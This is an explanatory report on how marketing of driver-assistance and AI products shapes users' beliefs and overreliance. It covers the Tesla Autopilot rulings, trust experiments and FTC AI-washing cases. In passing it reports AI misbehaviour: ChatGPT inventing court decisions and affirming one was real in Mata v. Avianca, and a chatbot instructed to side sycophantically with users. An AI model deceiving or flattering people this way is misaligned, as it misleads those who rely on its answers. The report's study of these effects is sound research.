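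While the case was under way, California enacted Section 24011.5 of its Vehicle Code in 2022, which bars companies from naming or describing a driver assistance feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe the car drives itself. Tesla's names were part of the reason for the law, according to legislative records cited in Trellis' *California DMV Seeks Suspension of Tesla's Licenses Over Self-Driving Claims*. In April 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains an offense of marketing a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

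An administrative law judge heard the California case over five days in July 2025. According to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, she found "Full Self-Driving" to be "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". She did not find "Autopilot" unambiguously false, but she considered it deliberately ambiguous, because a reasonable person could conclude that the car didn't need their constant attention. Tesla had long argued that an airplane's autopilot also needs a pilot. She rejected the claim that the website's sentence was about the future, because Tesla had written it in the present tense.

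California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced that the DMV had adopted her findings on December 16, 2025. She had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days, but the DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. On February 17, 2026, California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licenses. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

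Tesla sued to overturn the decision in a complaint dated four days before that announcement, arguing that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused. The judge had found that the marketing gave customers a false impression of what the software could do, according to *Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules*. Electrek reported that she had considered surveys of people who had seen Tesla's claims. Tesla's own polling expert found that the names at least partly confused about a third of buyers, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. That figure is only a rough guide, because Electrek is openly hostile to Tesla's marketing and doesn't give the poll's questions or sample.

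Adding "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving" should help drivers who thought the name meant nobody had to watch the road. But in the AAA experiment, nearly everyone already knew they had to pay attention, and the AutonoDrive group still overestimated the range of hazards the car would handle. A driver who accepts that she must supervise may still expect the car to brake for a deer, and so react later than she should. Researchers could test how much the added word helps by showing the name with it to one group of drivers and without it to another, then asking both about the same hazards.

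### Verdicts and settlements

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury put 33% of the blame on Tesla and awarded $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages (Autoblog, *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*). A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

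The plaintiffs' lawyers said that Tesla's choice of the word "Autopilot" showed it was willing to mislead people, according to Fortune (2025). Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, testified that the name creates "a mismatch in the consumer's head". In her view, people trust the car too much because autopilot works so well in aviation (Insurance Journal, *Tesla to Fight California's Claim It Overhypes Autopilot*, 2025).

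The verdict doesn't establish that the name caused the crash. The jury also considered how Tesla had designed and released the system, and McGee admitted he was wrong to let his phone distract him. Tesla maintains that its technology had nothing to do with the accident. The case is now on appeal, and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn or reduce the award, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

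In February 2023, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a fire truck on a California freeway at about 70 miles an hour, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. Their lawyers argued that the name "Autopilot" and Musk's statements had misled customers. In May 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria called the name misleading and let the fraudulent misrepresentation claim proceed. Tesla settled confidentially before a jury heard the case, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

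Buyers who sued Tesla over money had trouble proving which of them had seen its claims. *Class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (Tushnet, 2025) describes a suit over Tesla's claims that its cars had all the hardware they needed for full self-driving and that one would soon drive itself across the country. Tesla doesn't pay for traditional advertising, so these claims reached people through its website, newsletters, events and Musk's social media posts. In August 2025 the trial judge let California buyers sue as a group over the hardware claim, reasoning that almost anyone spending thousands of dollars on the self-driving package would have read about it on the website. She refused to let them do so over the cross-country claim, which Musk had made only a few times. One of his posts about it drew around 300 engagements.

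An appeals court later decertified the class because nothing proved that every member had seen the hardware statement on the website, Law360 reported in *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. It is easier to show that customers saw a product's name, since they can hardly buy a package called "Full Self-Driving" without reading those words.

### From Autopilot to "Copilot", "agent" and "AI employee"

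Sellers of chat and coding products also use names that describe a role. "Copilot", Microsoft's name for its AI assistants, comes from aviation, like "Autopilot", but it leaves the user in command, as "DriveAssist" does. It still implies that the helper is skilled, since a real copilot can land the plane alone. The objection from the NAD, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, was that Microsoft used one name for products that do different things. An "agent" acts on someone's behalf. An "AI employee" suggests someone who remembers last week's instructions, asks when something is unclear and takes responsibility for mistakes.

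The driving studies didn't test the names of other software products, so any lesson for those products is an inference. The safest inference is that telling users to check the output doesn't correct their beliefs about what the product can do. Suppose a company sells an "AI bookkeeper" with the instruction "review all entries." A customer may agree that she should review them but still assume the software would notice a duplicate invoice, and so not look for duplicates herself.

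After a drive that went well, more of the drivers believed the car would slow down for a tight curve, perhaps because they had come to think well of the system in general. Similarly, someone who has successfully used a coding agent for 20 simple fixes may trust it to change the payment system, although simple fixes are a poor test of whether it can do that.

The size of any effect is harder to predict. In Leffrang and Mueller's experiments, relabelling an algorithm didn't detectably change how far people followed its advice. The AAA researchers changed much more than a label. A software company's launch, with its videos and enthusiastic staff, is more like the AutonoDrive training than a one-word change.

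#### Physical danger

At 60 miles an hour a car travels about 350 feet in four seconds, so the driver has to supervise constantly, and a late check is often useless. A chatbot's user, by contrast, can usually take an hour to verify an answer before acting on it, and many answers, such as ideas for dinner, aren't worth checking.

AI agents that act before anyone reviews their work are more like cars, because an agent that can delete files or email customers may do harm while the user is away. But drivers have a strong reason to be careful, since they may die in a crash, while a user who sends out an agent's faulty report may harm other people instead of themselves.

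#### Feedback

A driver notices at once when her car drifts out of its lane. But dangerous failures are rare, so she may drive for months without learning where the limits are. Chatbots make mistakes more often, but many are hard to spot, such as an invented court case that looks real until someone searches for it.

Coding products fall in between. Developers get feedback from a crashing program as quickly as drivers do from a car, and they can write tests to get more. But a security hole gives no feedback until someone finds it. Names should therefore matter more where users would have to look for errors than where they routinely see whether the output works.

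#### The pace of improvement

California's case took about four and a half years from the first review to the decision. The delay didn't help Tesla, because the DMV concluded in December 2025 that the cars Tesla had described in 2021 still couldn't operate as autonomous vehicles. A case about a coding agent might turn out differently, because agents are improving quickly. If a regulator had opened a case in 2024 over Cognition's title "AI software engineer" and taken as long to decide it, the ruling would come in late 2028 and concern a product that nobody had used for years.

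A software product often keeps its name while the model behind it changes, so the same name can overstate what the product does at launch and understate it two years later. Tesla also updates its cars' software, but drivers still have to supervise a Level 2 system after each update. Users of coding agents have to keep working out which tasks still need their attention, and they can't tell from the name when those tasks have changed.

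## When inflated beliefs lead to overreliance

Anyone who blames marketing for overreliance needs four things to be true:

1. Sellers' claims raise people's beliefs about what a product can do.
2. The raised beliefs survive use of the product.
3. Those beliefs decide how much people check.
4. When people check less, more errors get through.

If any of these fails, an exaggerated claim may still be deceptive, but it doesn't cause overreliance.

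### What a false belief costs

Suppose a property manager uses an AI system to summarize leases. Checking a summary takes five minutes and catches every error, and she loses 60 minutes later for each error she misses. An advertisement has convinced her that the system is 95% reliable. She expects to lose 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes per lease by not checking, which is less than five, so she doesn't check. If the system is only 80% reliable, she loses an average of 12 minutes per lease. Over 100 leases, she loses 1,200 minutes to missed errors, while checking every summary would have taken 500. Her false belief therefore loses her 700 minutes, or nearly 12 hours.

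Her colleague makes the opposite mistake. He tried an early version and still thinks the system is 80% reliable, but it has improved to 95%. He spends 500 minutes checking 100 summaries, when he would have lost only 300 to errors by not checking, so he wastes 200 minutes. If he distrusts the system enough to write the summaries himself, at 20 minutes each, he spends 2,000 minutes, which is 1,500 more than using the system and checking everything. With these numbers, refusing to use a good product wastes more time than trusting a mediocre one.

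### Measuring overreliance

Experiments measure overreliance by how often people accept wrong advice, which *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls "detrimental adherence". Researchers also need to report how often people reject right advice ("detrimental override"), because the easiest way to reduce one error also increases the other.

A paper that reports only how much a warning reduces acceptance of wrong AI advice can make a harmful warning look successful. For example, a warning might cut acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 30%, but also cut acceptance of right advice from 80% to 50%. Across 100 cases in which the user and the AI disagree and one of them is right, the warning would prevent two mistakes and cause 27 if the AI were right in 90 of them. Even if the AI were right in only 50, the warning would prevent 10 mistakes and cause 15.

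Combining the two rates into one number can also hide the problem. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) divides the acceptance rate for helpful advice by the rate for unhelpful advice, and treats a higher ratio as more appropriate reliance. The imaginary warning raises that ratio from 1.6 to 1.67 while making people's answers worse. The paper also reports the separate rates, which are easier to interpret.

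### Do the beliefs form, and do they last?

Randomized experiments provide good evidence that capability claims raise people's expectations of a product. In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, a flattering landing page made people think better of a chatbot. Drivers expected more of the same car when its system was called "AutonoDrive". The best objection is that people pay less attention to real advertisements than to the materials in an experiment, though this applies less to product names and welcome screens.

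Evidence that the beliefs last is more mixed. In the second study of *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, 604 participants watched either a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or no video. Some then answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot before rating the mental capacities of such models. Among people who had seen the companion video, those who had already used the chatbot rated the models' cognitive capacities at 5.41 out of 7, compared with 5.83 for those who hadn't. Beliefs about emotional capacities didn't fade, perhaps because a factual quiz offers little evidence about feelings.

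In *Missing Pieces* (2024), a field study of gig drivers using an AI tool that gave them estimates, experience seemed to matter more than presentation. The way the tool presented its uncertainty affected how much drivers trusted it before they used it. Later, whether they planned to keep relying on it depended on how accurate its estimates had seemed, and their trust scores didn't help predict this any better.

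These drivers could compare an estimate with what happened, but many users of AI never find out whether an answer was right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) summarizes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people solved law school admission problems, some with an AI. In the first, the AI improved scores by about three points, but its users overestimated their scores by about four. An exaggerated belief is therefore most likely to last where mistakes stay hidden, which is also where it can do the most damage.

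### Do beliefs decide how much people check?

People who trust an AI system more seem to check it less. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between trust in a system and how often people followed its advice, and one of −0.29 between trust and their use of the underlying evidence. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Koch describes a similar pattern in a survey of 319 knowledge workers, who reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI. But correlations can't show whether the trust or the reduced checking came first. Someone who dislikes reading evidence may be quicker to trust a system.

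*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 126 people identified which of three cities a photograph showed, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI displayed a confidence score with each answer, averaging 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
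|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

People who saw the inflated scores also accepted more wrong advice. Their "misuse rate" was 41%, compared with 28% for people who saw accurate scores. Only about a quarter of the group shown inflated scores noticed that the AI was overconfident.

This is some of the clearest evidence that overstating a system's reliability makes people accept its mistakes, but it isn't direct evidence about marketing. The three groups reported similar trust in the AI overall, so the scores seem to have changed how people judged each answer rather than their general opinion of the system. An advertisement isn't on the screen when the user decides whether to accept an answer, so it has to work by changing that general opinion.

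Another objection is that people decide what to check for other reasons. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an interview study, one person verified information for university essays because it had to be correct. Another checked only answers that "seem wrong or unclear to me". Concern about the stakes is compatible with the argument, since the property manager's decision depends on how serious an error would be as well as how likely it is. Checking by instinct is a bigger problem for the argument, because a fluent, plausible error doesn't look wrong to anyone, so a skeptic who relies on instinct will miss it just as a believer does.

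Several experiments have also changed people's beliefs about an AI without detectably changing their reliance on it. In the study of videos about language models, for example, people's answers agreed with Theta's 74% to 77% of the time in every group. But most of these experiments were probably too small to show whether reliance changed. Morabito and colleagues' landing pages shifted perceived usefulness by 0.43 standard deviations. If the whole correlation of 0.43 between trust and following advice were causal, a shift of that size would change how often people follow advice by only about 0.18 standard deviations. An experiment would need roughly 470 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that, and the video study had about 150. This estimate is rough because the studies used different scales, but it suggests that most of these experiments would miss a modest effect of marketing.

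### Do checks catch the errors?

People can check an answer and still miss its errors. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* therefore distinguishes between attempted and successful verification, and notes that most studies measure neither directly.

If the property manager's check catches only half of the 80% reliable system's errors, checking 100 summaries takes 500 minutes and the errors she misses take another 600, for a total of 1,100. Without checking, she still loses 1,200 minutes to errors, so her false belief wastes 100 minutes instead of 700. If her check catches only two errors in five, the total with checking rises to 1,220 minutes, and the misleading advertisement saves her 20.

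Some people are poor at checking a model's answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants without specialist knowledge answered difficult multiple-choice questions after seeing a model's answer and explanation. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time. The model had been right on 39% of those questions, so more skepticism would not have helped them.

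The participants, however, could check answers only against their own knowledge and the model's explanation, whereas a programmer can run the code and a lawyer can look up the case. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), showing people either the relevant passages from a source or an AI-written explanation made them more efficient at judging AI answers, with no loss of accuracy. So marketing is likely to do the most harm when it discourages people from checking for errors they could have caught.

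### Causes inside the product

Even if overreliance is common, marketing may not be the main cause, because the product's own answers can persuade people too.

Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people across their experiments to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right answer and one wrong one, they would have rated the right one higher 54% of the time with long explanations, 57% with no explanation, and about 59% with the models' ordinary explanations. Guessing would give 50%, while the models' internal confidence scores rated the right answer higher 75% to 78% of the time. Those scores contained information about the models' reliability that their wording didn't convey.

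Steyvers and colleagues also found that people overestimated the models' accuracy. That result is less certain, because the researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right, so even a participant who knew how accurate it usually was would have overestimated its accuracy on these questions. The choice of questions doesn't undermine the finding about explanation length, because the same questions appeared with explanations of different lengths.

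Confident wording has a similar effect. People were much more likely to believe an answer that began "I am sure" than one that began "I am not sure". *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such signals are wrong. In the study, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated AI, which labeled its confidence as high, medium or low and was right half the time. When the AI's confidence was high for right advice and low for wrong advice, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. When the labels were reversed, accuracy rose by only two points.

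People accepted wrong advice that came with high confidence and rejected right advice that came with low confidence. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles. But the difference was in the same direction with the city photographs, where Li and colleagues assigned the confidence levels at random.

Chatbots can also make an answer sound well supported without showing the support. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 31.9% of them, the chatbot invoked research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved, so the real gap is probably smaller.

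Users' beliefs about themselves also matter. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, had 732 people judge whether people in photographs were over 21. Among people of equal ability, those one standard deviation better at knowing their own accuracy gained 20% more from AI help. Users can't learn how good their own judgment is from an advertisement, even an honest one. Habits also differ between countries. In the writing experiment by Gao and colleagues, Indian participants took 44% of their text from the AI and Americans took 18%, a gap about twice as large as the effect of the chart describing the AI's values.

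The remedy for overreliance depends on whether the marketing or the product causes it. Changing an advertisement can address overreliance caused by the advertisement, but it will leave most of the problem in place if the cause is the product's long, confident answers. The same company usually controls both, so the distinction does little to excuse the company.

### Studies that vary the message and the product

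To measure how much marketing adds to overreliance, researchers have to vary both what people hear about a product and how it behaves in the same experiment. A few studies have come close. Morabito and colleagues varied both the landing page and the model, but their creative tasks had no wrong answers, so they couldn't test whether participants would accept one. They also cite a 2019 study by Ming Yin and colleagues, which found that people's trust in a model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. A stated accuracy percentage is a simple capability claim, but it lacks the repetition and appeal of a marketing campaign.

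In the video study, Theta's answers could be right or wrong, and consistent or self-contradictory. People agreed with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the inconsistent ones. That 23-point gap was much larger than the roughly two-point gap between the most and least trusting video groups. But the videos did affect how people responded to inconsistency. Those who had learned to think of language models as machines agreed with only 57% of the inconsistent answers. A message may therefore have little effect on overall reliance but still affect whether people notice that something is wrong.

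These videos explained what language models are, and none of them promised that Theta was accurate. A closer test would show half the participants an advertisement for an "expert-level" assistant and the other half a plain description. Within each group, half would get confidently worded answers and half would get cautious ones. Participants could look up the facts, and the researchers would count how often they did, how much wrong advice they accepted and how much right advice they rejected. This would show whether an advertisement adds to people's reliance on a product when its answers are already confidently worded.

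### What corrections achieve

In their trial, Bo and colleagues compared three ways to reduce overreliance. They gave 400 people two logic questions from the US law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of beans in two photographed jars. After giving their own answer, people saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and answered again. One group saw only the advice. Another also saw a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw the words in the advice that expressed uncertainty highlighted in red, and a fourth saw reasoning that did not state the answer.

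| | Logic: accepted helpful advice | Logic: accepted unhelpful advice | Jars: moved toward helpful advice | Jars: moved toward unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| No stated answer | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

Leaving out the answer reduced overreliance in both tasks, but in the jar task it also made people ignore good advice much more often. On the logic questions, only the disclaimer significantly improved Bo and colleagues' ratio. This is weak evidence for the disclaimer, because the result only just reached significance (*p* = 0.04), the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for them, and the disclaimer had no such effect in the jar task. None of the interventions significantly improved people's final answers.

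A disclaimer may also lose its effect as people keep seeing it. People in the trial saw it four times in about ten minutes, but *The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out that AI products repeat the same standard text across many kinds of answers. Bo and colleagues expect users to learn to ignore it. The review of hallucinations found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions it covered. In one study it describes, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how they used its diagnostic advice.

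Stronger warnings have also had disappointing results. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. A label saying that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Labels saying that it might agree with users even when they were wrong reduced trust, but didn't reliably make people less convinced they were right.

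The researchers conclude that warnings can change what people think of an AI without reducing its influence. Another reading is that the labels hardly changed what people thought of the AI. Trust fell by only 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, so even if trust affects influence as much as the earlier correlation suggests, influence should have fallen by less than 0.1. The measured falls in people's confidence that they were right were 0.08 and 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero even in an experiment this large.

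More specific information seems to work better, though it can also lead people to reject correct advice. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, described in the review, telling people where an AI system tended to fail helped them catch its errors in three kinds of task. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on each answer. About three quarters now recognized an overconfident AI, up from one quarter, and they accepted incorrect advice less often. But they also rejected correct advice more often, and their results didn't significantly improve. Proposals to make sellers disclose how well their systems perform could run into the same problem.

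Changing the product means users don't have to remember a warning. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of answers to the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling which answers were right. Their own answers were no more accurate, because knowing when to doubt the model didn't tell them the right answer. Showing sources would give them somewhere to look, but in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, people who saw retrieved passages tended to reject too many right answers.

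Researchers also need to record directly whether people check an AI's answers, because agreement with the AI is a poor indicator of checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), how a model's uncertainty was displayed affected how often people consulted outside sources, but the group that agreed with the AI most wasn't the group that consulted them least.

### Evidence from real use

Outside the laboratory, it is easier to observe that people rely on AI than to learn why. In the saved conversations, users visibly checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers that could be checked. They may have checked others elsewhere, and the records don't show what advertising they had seen.

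Court cases sometimes record what a person believed. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US case from 2023, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer who did the research told the judge he had thought of ChatGPT as a "super search engine". Because of this false belief, he tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was. The court fined the lawyers. But he said he had learned of ChatGPT from his children and from articles, so it is hard to attribute his belief to OpenAI's advertising.

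The crash lawsuits over Tesla's Autopilot link reliance to a seller's claims more directly, though the juries and judges had to consider the cars' design as well as the name "Autopilot". For chatbots, the review of hallucinations found few direct studies of consumers in real settings. Most of the 18 studies it lists are experiments, and none varied a seller's advertising.

AI companies could fill much of this gap. A company could randomly show new customers one of two accurate welcome pages, one emphasizing what the product does well and the other emphasizing where it fails. It could then compare how often the two groups open cited sources, run tests or undo the product's work over the following months. Many software companies already run similar experiments to see which page sells more subscriptions.

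## When a capability claim is legally deceptive, and who has been charged

Researchers have not yet shown that an AI company's advertising makes its customers accept wrong answers, but regulators can act without that proof. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable people about something that mattered to them. The FTC filed 13 cases over "AI washing" between 2024 and May 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's alert *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026). AI washing means claiming that a product uses AI when it doesn't, or overstating what its AI can do. None of the cases on record is against a leading developer of AI models.

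### The FTC's test

The FTC (1983) set out its test in a policy statement addressed to Congress. The FTC Act bans deceptive practices without defining them, so the commissioners worked out a definition from earlier cases. They treat a practice as deceptive when all of these are true:

1. The seller makes a representation, leaves something out or does something else that is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
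3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

A company can make a representation outright or by implication. The words of an outright statement settle what the company claimed. The FTC can often work out an implied claim from the advertisement itself, but for less obvious implications it needs outside evidence, such as a consumer survey. Leaving out a fact is deceptive if people needed it to avoid a false belief. For example, a company might advertise its chatbot's score on a medical exam without mentioning that the answers were in the chatbot's training data.

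The FTC doesn't have to show that the claim fooled any customer. Sayyed (2026) points out in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* that the company's reason for making the claim doesn't matter either. A company can break the law by stating a false accuracy figure even if the executive who stated it sincerely believed it.

The reasonable consumer belongs to the audience the seller was targeting. The FTC would judge a launch post for programmers by what programmers know, and the same sentence in a Super Bowl ad by what the general public knows. Sellers aren't responsible for every odd misunderstanding, such as the 1983 statement's example of the few people who may think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if reasonable people could read a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. A company that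 calls its agent "autonomous" is therefore responsible for every meaning reasonable buyers take from the word, not only the one it intended.

The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, because a company is unlikely to pay to advertise something its customers don't care about. It usually presumes the same of claims about a product's performance, safety or cost. For other claims it may need evidence, such as a higher price for products with the advertised feature. The FTC also treats materiality as injury. Someone who pays for an AI tutor because of a false claim has been injured, in the FTC's sense, even if the tutor never gives her a wrong answer. A claim can therefore be legally deceptive even if no one relies too much on the product.

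### Net impression, puffery and forecasts

The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression, the message a reasonable person takes from the whole ad. The 1983 statement quotes an earlier case on looking at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". True sentences can together convey a false message, and accurate small print may not correct a false headline, because many people read only the headline. If an app is called "AI Doctor", a line at the bottom of the screen saying that it can make mistakes might not be enough to correct the impression the name gives. If a deceptive ad brought a buyer to the seller, telling her the truth later may not help either.

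The FTC generally doesn't bring cases over puffery, which is exaggerated praise that it thinks ordinary consumers don't take seriously. But the same words can be deceptive in a different setting. One company argued that calling its television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery. The FTC disagreed because the ad also made grossly exaggerated claims about the antenna, and "miracle" made those claims easier to believe.

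The statement has no separate rule for forecasts, but it does cover opinions, which are the closest category. The FTC usually doesn't challenge an opinion if consumers understand whose it is and how much weight it deserves. An opinion can be deceptive if the speaker doesn't honestly hold it, misrepresents their expertise or the basis for it, or leads people to take it as a statement of fact. If the same rule covers forecasts, whether a forecast is deceptive would depend on what the speaker believed and what evidence they had when making it, not on whether it came true.

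#### "98% accurate"

This is the easiest of the three claims to challenge. It is an explicit statement about performance, so the FTC would presume that it is material, and a test can show whether it is false. The dispute would probably be over what the 98% covers. A tool might be 98% accurate on academic papers and much worse on blog posts. If the company sells it for both, a reasonable buyer will take the figure to cover both, and the claim is deceptive even though the company can point to a real test. The seller also needs evidence for the figure when it makes the claim, so a later test that confirms a guess isn't enough.

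#### "The smartest AI"

The slogan "the smartest AI" is probably puffery when it appears alone on a billboard, since there is no agreed way to measure which AI is smartest. Sayyed puts several real slogans in the same class, including "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". If "the smartest AI" appears above a chart of test scores, readers will take it to mean that this model has the highest scores, which is false if the company left out a rival that scored higher.

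The FTC's assumption that people ignore such praise may be wrong for a particular slogan. Researchers could check by surveying people about what they think the slogan promises.

#### "Soon no one will code"

A case over this claim would be difficult because the claim is an opinion about the future with no date attached. An executive who says it in an interview may not be advertising, and the US Constitution protects general commentary more strongly than it protects advertising. The claim also may not be material in the FTC's sense. It might lead a teenager to give up computer science, which is serious, but the FTC's definition concerns choices about a product.

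The same words are riskier on a coding agent's sales page. An employer who reads there that his team will soon not need to code could reasonably conclude that the agent already does most of the work. If the company's own tests showed the agent failing most tasks, the FTC could treat the forecast as a false claim about what the agent can do now. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, advises companies to keep their plans separate from claims about current products, because present-tense claims need current evidence. Tesla unsuccessfully argued in California that a present-tense sentence on its website described the future.

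### Cases about what the product could do

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply, and it has continued to bring similar cases under a new administration. The DoNotPay case, from that first group, and three later ones show what the agency treats as a false or unsupported capability claim.

| Seller | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
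| DoNotPay | Its chatbot is "the world's first robot lawyer" | It never tested whether the chatbot matched a human lawyer | $193,000 |
| Evolv | Its AI scanner detects weapons and ignores harmless objects | It lacked support for its claims | None |
| Workado | Its detector of AI-written text is 98% accurate | Accuracy on general text was 53% | None |
| Cox Media Group and two smaller firms | Their AI picks up relevant conversations from smart devices to target ads | They had no such tool and resold email lists | $930,000 |

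The FTC alleged that DoNotPay didn't know how good its chatbot's legal advice was and hadn't hired lawyers to check it. The final order barred the company from advertising, without sufficient evidence, that the service performs like a real lawyer, and required it to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 (FTC, 2025). The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The case doesn't establish how good the chatbot's advice was.

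Evolv sells scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. In its complaint, the FTC described a student being stabbed at school with a seven-inch knife that the scanner had missed. *What Is Operation AI Comply?*, a trade-press guide from Everything PR News, reports that the 2024 order bars unsupported claims about weapons detection, false alarms, screening speed, labor costs and the use of AI. The order also gave certain schools 60 days to cancel their contracts. Evolv paid no money and did not admit wrongdoing, but the right to cancel may have been worth more than a small refund to a school with a long contract for a scanner it no longer trusted.

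Workado said it had developed its detector on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the model behind it mainly suited academic writing (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). Kim, a lawyer at Covington, notes that the FTC relied on independent testing. If the detector were 98% accurate, as Workado claimed, a website editor who ran 100 articles through it would get two wrong results. At the 53% accuracy found in testing, she would get 47, compared with about 50 from tossing a coin. The final order of August 2025 requires Workado to hold reliable evidence for any future accuracy claim, notify users and report on its compliance.

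The Cox Media Group case differs from the others because the FTC alleged that the product didn't exist. The company told small businesses that its "Active Listening" tool could pick up what people said near their smart devices, and that those people had agreed to this. According to the FTC, the company collected no voice data and instead bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. DiResta reports that the proposed orders would require Cox to pay $880,000 and the two smaller firms to pay $25,000 each. The FTC plans to use the money for refunds.

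Seven of the last eight cases in DLA Piper's count, including Cox, involved claims made to other businesses. Fleischaker reports more than a dozen AI-washing cases in 2025 alone. That is hard to reconcile with DLA Piper's earlier *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026), which counted only three new cases between April 2025 and early February 2026.

These counts may also miss cases from autumn 2026. Everything PR News updated its guide on October 18, 2026 and listed no cases newer than the summer, but the guide also left out Cox, so it is weak evidence that there were none.

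### Earnings claims that mention AI

The largest judgments came from cases about money-making schemes. Air AI sold conversational AI to entrepreneurs and small businesses. The FTC alleged that the company falsely told buyers they were likely to earn substantial sums, and that it promised refunds it didn't give. The settlement, announced in March 2026, includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC suspended all but $50,000 of it because the company and its operators couldn't pay. The settlement also bans them from selling business opportunities.

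FBA Machine guaranteed buyers an income from online shops run with "AI-powered software". According to DiResta, the FTC put the buyers' losses at more than $15 million and obtained a partly suspended judgment of $15.7 million. The FTC separately accused Empire Holdings of promising an "AI-powered Ecommerce Empire" to people who paid almost $2,000 for training or tens of thousands of dollars for a ready-made shop.

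These advertisements mention AI, but their deceptive claims are about income. The software could work exactly as described and the buyer could still lose her savings, because owning a shop doesn't bring in customers. The FTC's case would be much the same if the seller had promised that income from a course on selling candles. The case against Cleo AI, which agreed to pay $17 million in March 2025, has even less to do with capability claims. Cleo used AI to decide how much cash to advance to its customers, and the FTC accused it of misleading them about how much they would get and when.

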